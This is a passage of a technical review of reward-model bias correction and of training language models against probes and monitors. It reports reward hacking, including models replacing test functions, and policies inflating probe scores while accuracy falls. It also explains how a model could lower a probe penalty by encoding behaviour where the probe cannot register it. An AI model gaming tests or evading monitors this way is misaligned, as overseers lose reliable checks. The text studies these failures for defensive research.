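Counting these errors requires pairs of answers that differ in one known flaw. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 such pairs with 13 kinds of flaw. For 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised questions and sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to add one flaw while keeping the length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers are about 1% longer on average, so length explains little. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing test of whether evaluators can tell which answer follows an instruction.

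Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on 967 pairs of answers. The models gave the sound answer the higher score in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. An 8-billion-parameter model was the most accurate, followed by a 3-billion one and then the 20-billion one, so size mattered less than one might expect. Accuracy varied much more between kinds of flaw than between models, as these five kinds of legal flaw show.

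| Flaw | Average preference for the sound answer | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed burden of proof | 97.0% | 87.1% | 100% |
| Made-up sources | 76.8% | 33.9% | 98.4% |
| Irrelevant extra citations | 70.5% | 46.3% | 95.5% |
| Missing element of a legal test | 62.0% | 45.7% | 78.6% |
| Removed caveats | 60.0% | 21.4% | 77.1% |

The reward models nearly always gave a lower score to an answer that contradicted the law by reversing the burden of proof. They did much worse when an answer omitted caveats. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the answer with its caveats intact higher in only 15 of 70 pairs, and FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-8B did so in 28.

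A low rate doesn't show whether the head misreads the flaw or misses it. The cosine between w and the average change in activation from the sound answer to the flawed one is more informative, and Liu and colleagues report it for up to 20 training pairs per flaw. For removed caveats in GRM, the cosine was 0.334, about 18 times the typical size for a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, and the flawed answer scored higher in all 20 pairs, so that head rewards the absence of caveats. In Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B, the cosine was 0.003 and the flawed answer scored higher in 10 of 20 pairs, so removing caveats hardly changed the average score. But 20 pairs is a small sample, and the same model scored the sound answer higher in 71% of the 70 test pairs, so it may only partly miss this flaw.

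### Subtracting a direction from the head

If a head rewards a flaw, one repair is to subtract the offending part of w. HARVE does this without retraining the network:

1. Choose the three or four kinds of legal flaw on which the reward model does worst in the training pairs.
2. For each kind, keep only the pairs in which the flawed answer scores higher. Average the change in the final activation from the sound answer to the flawed one, and scale the result to length 1.
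3. Let P be the orthogonal projection onto the span of these directions.
4. Replace w with w − αPw, and choose the strength α on separate pairs.

The edited head's component in the span of these directions is (1 − α)Pw, which is zero at α = 1 and changes sign when α is larger.

In the legal example, suppose the flawed answers have one more citation and one fewer caveat, so their direction is (0, 1, −1). Then Pw = (0, 1, −1), and α = 1 turns the head (1, 2, 0) into (1, 1, 1). Subtraction corrects the head's misreading of citations, and it also gives weight to caveats, which the head had missed, because the direction combines the two differences. Subtraction can't correct a miss alone, though. If the flawed answers differed only in caveats, the direction would be (0, 0, −1), Pw would be zero, and no value of α would change the head.

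Step 2 helps HARVE get around this limit by keeping only pairs in which the head scores the flawed answer higher, so the average change must have a positive component along w. For removed caveats in the small Skywork model, the cosine rose from 0.003 to 0.158 when the calculation used only the ten misjudged pairs. Averaged over models and flaws, it rose from −0.05 to 0.24. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that misjudged pairs better isolate what the head rewards. But the selection guarantees a positive cosine, so the same pattern would appear if the head's mistakes came from noise.

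The edit worked well on the flaws it targeted. These averages weight the eight reward models equally, and the fine-tuned column shows the stronger of two fine-tuning baselines.

| Preference for the better answer | Original | Fine-tuned | HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flaws | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| Other flaws in RewardHackBench | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |

The paper reports a gain of 21.1 points on targeted flaws, but its per-model results average 24.0. On the other flaws, HARVE lowered the rate in three of the eight models. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a test that covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, the average rose from 56.4% to 61.7%. About half of the total gain came from one model, RM-Mistral-7B. The test is not fully independent, because Liu and colleagues also looked at RM-Bench results when they chose α.

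The comparison with fine-tuning is less decisive than it looks in the table, because the baselines were small adapters trained for three passes over at most 942 pairs, with the reward head frozen. Training for longer and updating the head as well might have produced better results.

All eight values of α are above 1, ranging from 1.10 to 2.50. With α = 1, the average score difference on the misjudged training pairs of each targeted kind is exactly zero, so the head would still misjudge many of those pairs. A larger α shifts the average in favour of the sound answer. RM-Mistral uses α = 2.50, which reverses the sign of the head's weight in the edited subspace and makes it 1.5 times its original size, so the head penalizes the cue rather than ignoring it.

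In another experiment, Liu and colleagues split each direction into a part shared with general writing style and a remainder. On the targeted flaws, removing the style part lowered the preference rate by 0.8 points on average, removing the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that reward hacking comes from directions that interact.

A linear head offers a simpler explanation. If a single direction is split into two orthogonal parts, the drops in the average score gap from removing each part add up exactly to the drop from removing the whole. But a preference changes only when the gap crosses zero. If a flawed answer leads by 2 points and removing each part reduces that lead by 1.25, removing one part leaves the flawed answer ahead by 0.75, while removing both puts the sound answer ahead by 0.5.

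### Projecting a cue out of the activation

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) use a method they call nulling, which changes the head's input but not the head itself. For each cue, they compute a difference of class means, such as that between verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions, and scale it to a vector p of length 1. They then replace each activation h with h − α(p·h)p. For several cues, they first make the directions orthogonal and then use h − αPh, where P is the projection onto the span of those directions.

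With the same P, this is equivalent to editing the head. Because P is symmetric,

w·(h − αPh) = w·h − αw·(Ph) = (w − αPw)·h.

Editing the activation and editing the head give the same score for every α. In the legal example, the original head (1, 2, 0) gives the activation (1, 3, 1) a score of 7. Projecting the direction (0, 1, −1) out of the activation gives (1, 2, 2), which scores 5 under the original head. Projecting the same direction out of the head instead gives (1, 1, 1), and the original activation also scores 5 under this edited head.

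HARVE finds its directions by comparing sound answers with flawed ones, so a direction includes whatever distinguishes the two. Fein and colleagues instead try to vary only the cue. With α = 1, which they use in almost all their experiments, nulling makes the average scores of the two classes exactly equal on the data used to find p.

They tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older model based on DeBERTa. To measure length bias, they used grade-school math problems with incorrect answers of about 184 words, correct answers of about 171 words, and verbose versions of the correct answers of about 477 words. An unbiased model would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one just as often when the correct answer is verbose as when it is concise.

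| Reward model | Concise correct answer preferred, before → after nulling | Verbose correct answer preferred, before → after nulling |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

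DeBERTa rewarded length, while the four newer models penalized it. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. Nulling narrowed the gap in all five models, though only slightly in Skywork-Llama-8B. In DeBERTa, it lowered the result for verbose answers to about chance, because the model could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers without the length cue.

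Bias against uncertainty was easier to remove. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and compared them with incorrect ones. The hedge lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average before nulling and had almost no average effect afterwards.

Results were mixed for position bias, a tendency to favour answers by their place in a list. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. For Skywork-Llama-8B it stayed at about 7.6, and for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B it fell only from 17.2 to 16.0.

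Nulling did little damage to general performance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a common test of reward models, was 70.1% before nulling and between 69.3% and 70.1% after nulling length, position, uncertainty or a combination of cues. Fein and colleagues report that any loss is reliably smaller than 5 points. That margin is lenient, because roughly 5 points separate the top five models on the test's leaderboard.

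Removing a length direction found on one dataset does not make the score independent of length on other data, because the direction captures only part of how a reward model responds to length. On RewardBench 2, removing it reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067 in DeBERTa but raised it from 0.369 to 0.441 in AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues expected some increase in models that had overcorrected, but the AllenAI model already gave longer answers higher scores on this test, even though it penalized verbose answers to math problems.

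### Biases that resist nulling

Nulling worked less well on sycophancy, here meaning undue agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and tried to null the direction that separates agreement from disagreement. Averaged over the five reward models and four datasets, wrong suggestions misled the models in 44% of cases before nulling and 38% after. But the rate at which a correct suggestion fixed a model's own mistake also fell, from 51% to 27%. On mathematics questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse on both measures: wrong suggestions misled it more often (75.6% to 88.7%), and correct ones fixed its mistakes less often (96.3% to 27.6%).

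Agreement deserves a reward only when the user is right. Subtracting a fixed direction has the same effect whether the user is right or wrong, so it removes useful agreement along with the harmful kind. A better correction would need other information in the activation about whether the user's suggestion is correct.

Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to model style as resistant, on weaker evidence. They measured how probable each of 4,800 responses was under each of ten language models, compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. For each of the five reward models, the correlation averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value. The largest correlation, 0.37, was between the rewards of Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All five reward models, including those not built on a Qwen model, favoured text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,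 so part of the correlation may reflect real quality.

Their case for resistance rests on a test similar to INLP. Linear classifiers could distinguish styles, and removing one direction did not consistently stop them. They did not null a style direction and measure the effect on rewards. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2026) proposes a training method that draws on information theory to address biases that simple linear correlation does not capture.

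### Wanted and unwanted insensitivity

Nulling replaces some directions in the head's null space with others but leaves its dimension unchanged, unless it removes w completely. The original legal head (1, 2, 0) ignores caveats, and so does the head (1, 0, 0) that remains after nulling citations. The original head gives no credit for the change (2, −1, 0), which adds two units of soundness and removes one citation. The new head also ignores citations, so the same change raises its score by 2.

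Insensitivity to citations is wanted here because they don't affect an answer's value. Insensitivity to caveats is unwanted because they do.

Many cues carry some useful information, which makes the choice harder. In one experiment, Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answer. They checked whether a reward model preferred confident statements on the questions it could answer correctly itself. The table gives the rank correlation between the confidence level the model preferred and whether it could answer correctly.

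| Reward model | Original | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Complete nulling improved the head that used confidence badly and damaged the two that already used it fairly well. For those two, partial nulling preserved or improved the correlation.

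Nulling the uncertainty cue involved a similar trade-off. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B almost always preferred a direct answer to a hedged one, whether or not it answered the question correctly. Nulling improved its preferences on questions that it got wrong, where it had favoured the direct version 98.6% of the time and now did so 33.7% of the time. But on questions that it got right, where the direct version was the better choice, the rate also fell, from 99.7% to 65.4%.

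### An edited head under optimization

After nulling removes a cue's weight, the head neither rewards nor penalizes the cue, but training can still change it through its covariance with the rest of the reward. If citations had a covariance of 0.3 with soundness, training against the nulled head (1, 0, 0) would still raise them by 0.3. Another reward or ordinary drift could move them further, and only the KL penalty would hold them back. These changes are harmless as long as the cue doesn't affect quality, but a cue that is irrelevant in ordinary answers may matter at extremes. For example, a slightly longer answer may be just as good, but one ten times longer wastes the reader's time.

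Nulling also changes how the policy treats other properties. If a head gives a cue weight w_c, removing that weight changes the average of another property by

−w_c × Cov(cue, property) / β.

In the original example, removing the weight on citations raises caveats by 1.2 relative to training with the original head. If answers with many citations tend to have more caveats, with a covariance of +0.6, training with the original head raises caveats by 1.2 and the real value by 2.2. With the citation weight removed, training leaves caveats unchanged and raises the real value by only 1.

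Tests on a fixed set of answers could not distinguish these two cases, because the reward model and the edit are identical and only the starting policy differs. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed distribution of responses can always distinguish an edit that removes a bias from one that makes the policy exploit another cue instead or lowers the true reward. This holds even if the test has access to the true reward of every response. Comparing the policies trained before and after the edit is enough to tell them apart, if the comparison measures the true reward and all the other cues of concern.

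The proof requires test responses that come from a different distribution than the starting policy's. One can reweight responses from the starting policy to estimate what training will do, but the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the policy rarely produces. Fixed tests can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with that of reinforcement learning.

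Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, a count that includes the reviewers' own retests of two methods. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track a stated set of other cues.

### Evidence from optimized policies

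None of these papers reports using reinforcement learning to train a policy against a HARVE-edited head or a reward model with nulled activations. Liu and colleagues list this among their work's limitations. The closest evidence on nulling comes from best-of-64 selection, in which a language model generates 64 answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

Fein and colleagues had the five reward models choose among answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with and without the length direction nulled in each. On mathematics problems, nulling raised the average accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. The gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. On the open-ended prompts of AlpacaEval, nulling improved the choices of four reward models, with win rates over the original models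 of 51.5% to 54.4% in an automatic comparison that adjusts for length. It made AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices worse, with a win rate of 46.2%.

A second method in the same test subtracts from each score the typical reward for an answer of that length, using a curve fitted across all prompts. This cut the average absolute correlation between length and reward across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-64 compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, the accuracy of the selected mathematics answers fell by 3.6 points. Nulling reduced the correlation within prompts to 0.035.

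Best-of-64 is a mild form of optimization. It moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2, and it can select only from answers the starting model already writes. Reinforcement learning can keep changing the policy and make rare answers common.

Lamparth and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with a length penalty instead of an edited head. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The reward was the score from a Skywork model minus λ for every 100 tokens. They did four runs for each value of λ.

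| Average result | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence in trivia answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Without the length penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to the starting model's, so the penalty caused the change rather than reinforcement learning in general. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimization pressure moved from length to confidence, because a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models tend to favour confident answers.

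The loss of accuracy is better supported than that explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 points added. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward model gave more credit for confidence in these runs, and shorter responses may also have lowered accuracy by leaving less room to work out an answer. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

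A length penalty lowers the reward for longer answers, so it resembles HARVE with α above 1 more than it resembles nulling. A policy trained against a nulled head would not be pushed towards short answers, and its answers could get longer or shorter.

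## What happens when a probe becomes part of the training objective

Suppose a developer penalizes a policy for high scores on a toxicity probe, and the scores fall during training. The policy may have become less toxic. Or it may be as toxic as before but encode toxicity in a way the probe doesn't detect, because the objective rewarded low scores rather than polite text. The encoding may also have drifted for reasons unrelated to the penalty, making the old probe less accurate. These outcomes can occur together, for example if toxic responses become rarer and the remaining ones become harder to detect.

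A text classifier or a human reader can count toxic responses without using the probe, which shows whether the behaviour stopped. For deception there may be no reliable alternative to a probe, so developers have to compare several probes.

### Held-out and retrained probes

A held-out probe is trained before the policy's training starts but stays out of the objective. A retrained probe is fitted afresh to the activations of the trained model. In simple cases, we would expect these results:

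| What happened | Probe in the objective | Held-out probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour stopped | Works on the few remaining cases | Works | Works if enough cases remain |
| The behaviour continues unregistered | Fails | Often works | Usually works |
| The encoding drifted | Fails | Usually fails | Usually works |

A held-out probe can show that a change was specific to the probe in the objective, but the two probes are rarely independent. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten toxicity probes on separate sets of 500 examples, and the average cosine between their weight vectors was 0.25. If two vectors with this cosine have length 1, moving an activation along one changes the other probe's score by a quarter as much as the first's. Optimizing against one probe can therefore also degrade a held-out probe, and the result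 looks like drift.

If a retrained probe works, the developer still can't tell drift from exploitation without a control run that has no probe in the objective, because both can leave the information in place. A working probe also doesn't show that the behaviour continues, since the activations behind a polite reply to an abusive comment may still record that the comment was abusive. If the retrained probe fails, the reason may be that training succeeded and left too few positive examples to learn from. Retraining also requires new labels, which are hard to get for behaviours that only a probe can detect.

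A probe's threshold can also stop working while its AUROC stays high. In ten reinforcement learning runs in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a probe from the starting model was supposed to give positive scores to problems with a derivable answer and negative scores to the others. After training, problems without a derivable answer also had positive average scores, between 2 and 13. Problems with a derivable answer still had higher averages, between 22 and 27, and the AUROC was 0.92 to 0.99, so a new threshold would correct much of the error.

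### Drift without pressure on the probe

To judge whether a model has exploited a probe, we need to know how much probes decay when nobody trains against them. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested this on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The probes detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan kept the probes fixed while fine-tuning the models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

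AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the combinations of model, probe, layer and update, and the median loss was 0.037. In 14% of the combinations, it ended below 0.70. Storing the weights at lower precision, which barely changes what the model computes, caused a drop of at least 0.05 in only about 2% of cases. Across all updates, 57% of the tests of the personal information probe showed a drop that large, compared with 8% for the unsafe request probe.

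In 42 cases that Duan examined further, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information was still present. Most of these probes took the last token of the prompt as their input. In a smaller test, probes on the model's responses lost an average of 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts, so drift may matter more for probes that monitor what a model writes.

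Probes degrade by different amounts in other studies. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports losses of roughly 0.08 to 0.10 in a 3-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning on refusals. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, but a linear map plus a constant, fitted without labels, restored them in all nine cases tested. The same paper describes a separate failure in which retrained probes also lost accuracy, which suggests the information itself was gone.

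A loss of 0.05 or even 0.10 after training against a probe is weak evidence of exploitation unless a control run shows a smaller loss.

### Preference training with a toxicity probe

Wehner and Fritz used a version of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, that had no alignment training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic internet comments. A linear probe scored the average activation over each reply. They then paired the lowest-scoring reply, labeled as preferred, with the highest-scoring reply, labeled as rejected.

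They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on such pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) in place of the score r, where π is the policy and π₀ the starting model. The loss starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, as in this study, it falls to 0.49 if the policy makes the preferred reply ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely.

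In a comparison run, a text classifier chose the pairs instead. The same classifier measured toxicity in all the runs. The starting model's replies were toxic 23% of the time.

| Pairs chosen by | Toxic replies | AUROC of probes used in training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
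| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity fell in every run, and the probes used in training still detected the toxicity that remained. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training favors keeping the features that distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones.

The design could explain more simply why the policy didn't exploit the probe. The probe scored the replies once, before training began, and the loss depended only on the probabilities of text, so the policy had nothing to gain from encoding toxicity differently. The same is true of the run with the text classifier, so pressure on the encoding can't explain why the probes did worse in that run. Differences between the pairs selected by the two methods may have contributed, as may chance.

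The 0.770 figure probably understates how much information remained. The held-out probes, which are also linear, reached 0.866 after the same training, so the retrained probes did not find the best linear readout. At a toxicity rate of 11%, 500 replies include only about 55 toxic examples to learn from.

Each result comes from a single run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 14% is three replies. Toxicity is also easy to see in text, so it is a weak test of a method meant for hidden behaviours. Wehner and Fritz say they can't tell whether the trained model has stopped representing toxic content internally or still represents it while writing polite replies.

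### A probe in the loss

In another set of runs, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model to imitate 10,000 toxic comments and added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity directly to the usual prediction loss. Gradients passed through the probe into the model, but the probe stayed fixed. This penalty could be useful for learning from unfiltered text without picking up its tone.

| Penalty | Toxic replies | AUROC of probes used in training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of retrained probes |
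|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes, used in turn | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The penalty did little to limit toxicity, which was 22% before training and rose during it. With one probe in the loss, that probe's AUROC was 0.032 lower than in the control run, the held-out probes' AUROC was 0.010 lower, and the retrained probes' was 0.015 higher. Exploitation of the probe would produce this pattern, but the differences are small and come from single runs.

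Wehner and Fritz suspect that training mainly lowered all the scores and left their order intact. Subtracting the same multiple of w from every activation would do this. It would reduce the penalty without changing AUROC, and the behaviour would also stay the same if later layers ignored the shift. All the training text was toxic, so the penalty did not require the model to score toxic and harmless text differently. The shift is along w, so it lies outside the probe's null space. A model can thus reduce a probe penalty without changing its behaviour, either by encoding the behaviour where the probe doesn't register it or by changing the score in a way that later layers don't use.

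*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares fixed probes with probes that are updated as the model changes. The models wrote responses, and each token added max(0, 1 + z) to the loss, where z is the probe's score and positive scores indicate harm. Tokens with a score of −1 or less therefore added nothing. A KL penalty on ordinary instructions limited other changes. The harmfulness experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose tendency to refuse had been removed and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had no safety training.

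With fixed probes, the loss fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. This happened in both models and with every type of probe, linear or not. In stress tests, other researchers have also kept a behaviour in place while fixed probes stopped detecting it.

In the other runs, the researchers trained the probes a little further after every model update, using the same labelled texts but the current model's activations. A uniform shift in activations then brings no lasting gain, because the updated probe can adjust its constant b. Harmfulness fell substantially, and the models' scores on general tests changed little. The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes and tested whether it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with several per layer.

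Retrained linear probes still worked on these models. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness (0.88 and 0.89 before training) and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty (0.99 before training). These results on fixed sets of labelled texts show that the models still represent the difference between the two classes, but they are less informative about whether a probe would catch the harmful responses that a trained model still writes.

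The models also became less harmful without learning to refuse, as outright refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests. Many responses changed the subject or contained nothing usable, and a large share, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text. The probe's score had improved along with the behaviour, but the objective didn't specify what a good answer was. In the honesty experiments, by contrast, the responses stayed coherent and often challenged the false premise.

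### Probe rewards for correcting hallucinations

Prasad and colleagues also trained a model with probes, but gave it no way to profit from a changed encoding, since the reward probes took their input from a frozen copy of the starting model. Their complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma 3 model. Three effects contributed:

- The trained policy made fewer false claims even without help from the probes, which accounts for 10 percentage points.
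- The system inserted corrections and retractions while the policy was still writing, and this made later errors less likely (35 points).
- The corrections and retractions resolved some of the remaining hallucinations (13 points).

Training accounts for only part of the 58% figure. Prasad and colleagues found that inserting corrections from the untrained model prevented 24.9% of hallucinations by improving the text that followed. The 58% also depends on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

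The trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, almost the same as the original 63.6, so it did not reduce its hallucinations by saying less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, preferred the trained policy's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, so their general quality seems unchanged. However, Gemini also labelled the probes' training data and measured the final hallucination rates. Prasad and colleagues checked many of its judgements by hand, but any remaining systematic error could affect both the reward and the evaluation.

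The reward probes still worked on the trained policy's activations, so Prasad and colleagues conclude that the model could change its behaviour far more easily than its representations. Their setup doesn't really compare the two, because the policy could earn reward only through its text.

The probes are also not linear, because they use attention to decide how much each token counts. A simple attention probe has two weight vectors, q and w, and computes

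score = Σ a_t (w·h_t),

where the sum runs over tokens and the weights a_t come from a softmax over the values q·h_t. A change to an activation that is orthogonal to both q and w never affects the score, so at each token such a probe still has an exact null space of at least d − 2 dimensions. Other changes may or may not cancel, depending on the rest of the text. With more attention heads there are more vectors to satisfy, but usually far fewer than d.

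### A probe as the only reward

A Stanford student project found that a nearly perfect probe can work very badly as a reward. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. Yeung and Ramaswamy first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B using a program that checks the answers. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning then predicted whether its next answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.98.

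Using the probe to pick the highest-scoring of 16 finished answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But when training continued with the probe's score as the only reward, the score diverged from the checker's verdict.

| Training step | Average probe score | Average score from the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 |
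| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 |

The project describes this as a loss of 25 points of accuracy, which somewhat understates the loss because the checker gives 0.1 to a wrong answer in the right format. In a separate evaluation, the share of responses whose first answer was correct fell from 55.0% to 23.6%. In another run, which started from a model without prior reinforcement learning, that share fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

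The probe had learned to reward a style of writing. During ordinary training, phrases such as "step by step" and "this works" appeared more often in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of such markers in the run that ended at 7.3%. Every response contained at least three of them, compared with 15% of responses after ordinary training, and the number of markers no longer predicted correctness. The policy used more of this style because the probe scored it as correctness, just as a reward head may score length as quality.

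Gradients did not pass through the probe in this experiment. The probe took its input from a copy of the policy, which Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round, so changes in the policy's encoding could affect later rewards. But much of the exploit was visible in the text, and a probe on a copy that was never updated might well have rewarded it too.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether the probe's direction influences the model's answers. Before training with the probe as the reward, adding this direction to the activations affected accuracy about as much as adding a random one. After training, adding it gave accuracy 8.3 points higher than adding a random direction at one strength, and 5.2 points lower at a greater strength. They interpret the increase as a sign that training had made the direction partly causal, but the evidence is weak because there were only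 97 test cases.

Training didn't collapse in two runs that used the probe but kept the checker in the reward. In the first, the reward was the probe's score times the checker's, so a wrong answer earned at most 0.1, however well it scored on the probe. First-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% when the checker was the only reward. In the second, the probe only selected the best four of every eight responses for training, and accuracy was 59.8%. Neither gain is statistically significant in an analysis that uses one response per problem.

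Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the pattern to how much "gradient access" the policy has to the probe. A more exact explanation is how much reward the policy can earn from a high probe score alone.

### Penalties and screening for reward hacking

In other experiments, the policy earns a reward for its task, and the probe can only lower it. One benchmark gives Qwen3-4B programming problems with a loophole that lets the model replace the function that tests its code. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning without safeguards, the model exploited the loophole in about 79% of its answers.

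The benchmark compares two ways to use a monitor. A penalty subtracts points from responses that the monitor flags, and screening leaves those responses out of the update. A perfectly accurate monitor reduced the rate of hacking to about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Screening removes the successful hacks but doesn't discourage related behaviour. For example, responses that replaced the tests and also solved the problem kept becoming more common.

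A linear probe also worked well as a penalty, with no hacking in the final evaluation. When the probe was used for screening, one of three runs ended in widespread hacking. A penalty based on the true labels, with 10% of them deliberately reversed, led to hacking in 15% of answers on average, again because of one run out of three. The probe penalty did better than this, although the probe was only 80% accurate during training.

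The size of the penalty explains how hacking could survive a monitor that is 90% accurate. A hack earned 3.5 points if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it, for an average of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest but wrong answer earned at most 0.5, so hacking still earned more on average. Raising the penalty from 3 points to 4 would have lowered the average reward for hacking to −0.1. The share of hacks that the monitor misses matters here, and overall accuracy doesn't measure it.

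In the runs that ended in hacking, the accuracy of the learned monitors fell by about 16 points during training. There were too few such runs to tell whether the policy had exploited the monitors or the monitors had decayed without being exploited.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied a similar loophole in two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Their probe was a difference of class means, computed from 60 pairs of sentences about taking shortcuts, none of which concerned programming. For each response, they measured how many standard deviations z its score lay above the average of its group. If z was positive, they multiplied the reward by

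1 − α σ(z)

before computing the advantage, which is how much better a response did than the others in its group.

| Hacking rate after training | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Language model as judge | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Shortcut direction, α = 2 | 24.9% | 15.1% |

At α = 2, what Wu and Tang call a discount turns a positive reward negative for any response that scores above average, because the factor is negative for every positive z. A successful hack normally earned 3.5 points. At z = 1, it earns −1.6 with α = 2 and 0.94 with α = 1. That last figure is still more than the 0.5 points for honest code that runs but fails the tests, which probably explains why Phi-4-mini still hacked in 84.0% of cases with α = 1.

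The method also preserved much of the model's ability to solve problems. Without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the programming problems after training with the penalty. It solved 1.2% after training without the penalty, and 15.2% after training with no loophole.

Wu and Tang report that the shortcut direction hardly changed during reinforcement learning, with a cosine of at least 0.99 between the original and newly computed directions. But they checked this only on models trained without the penalty, where nothing rewarded a change in the direction. They don't report a retrained probe for the penalized models, so it is unclear whether the remaining hacks have low shortcut scores.

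### Why the results differ

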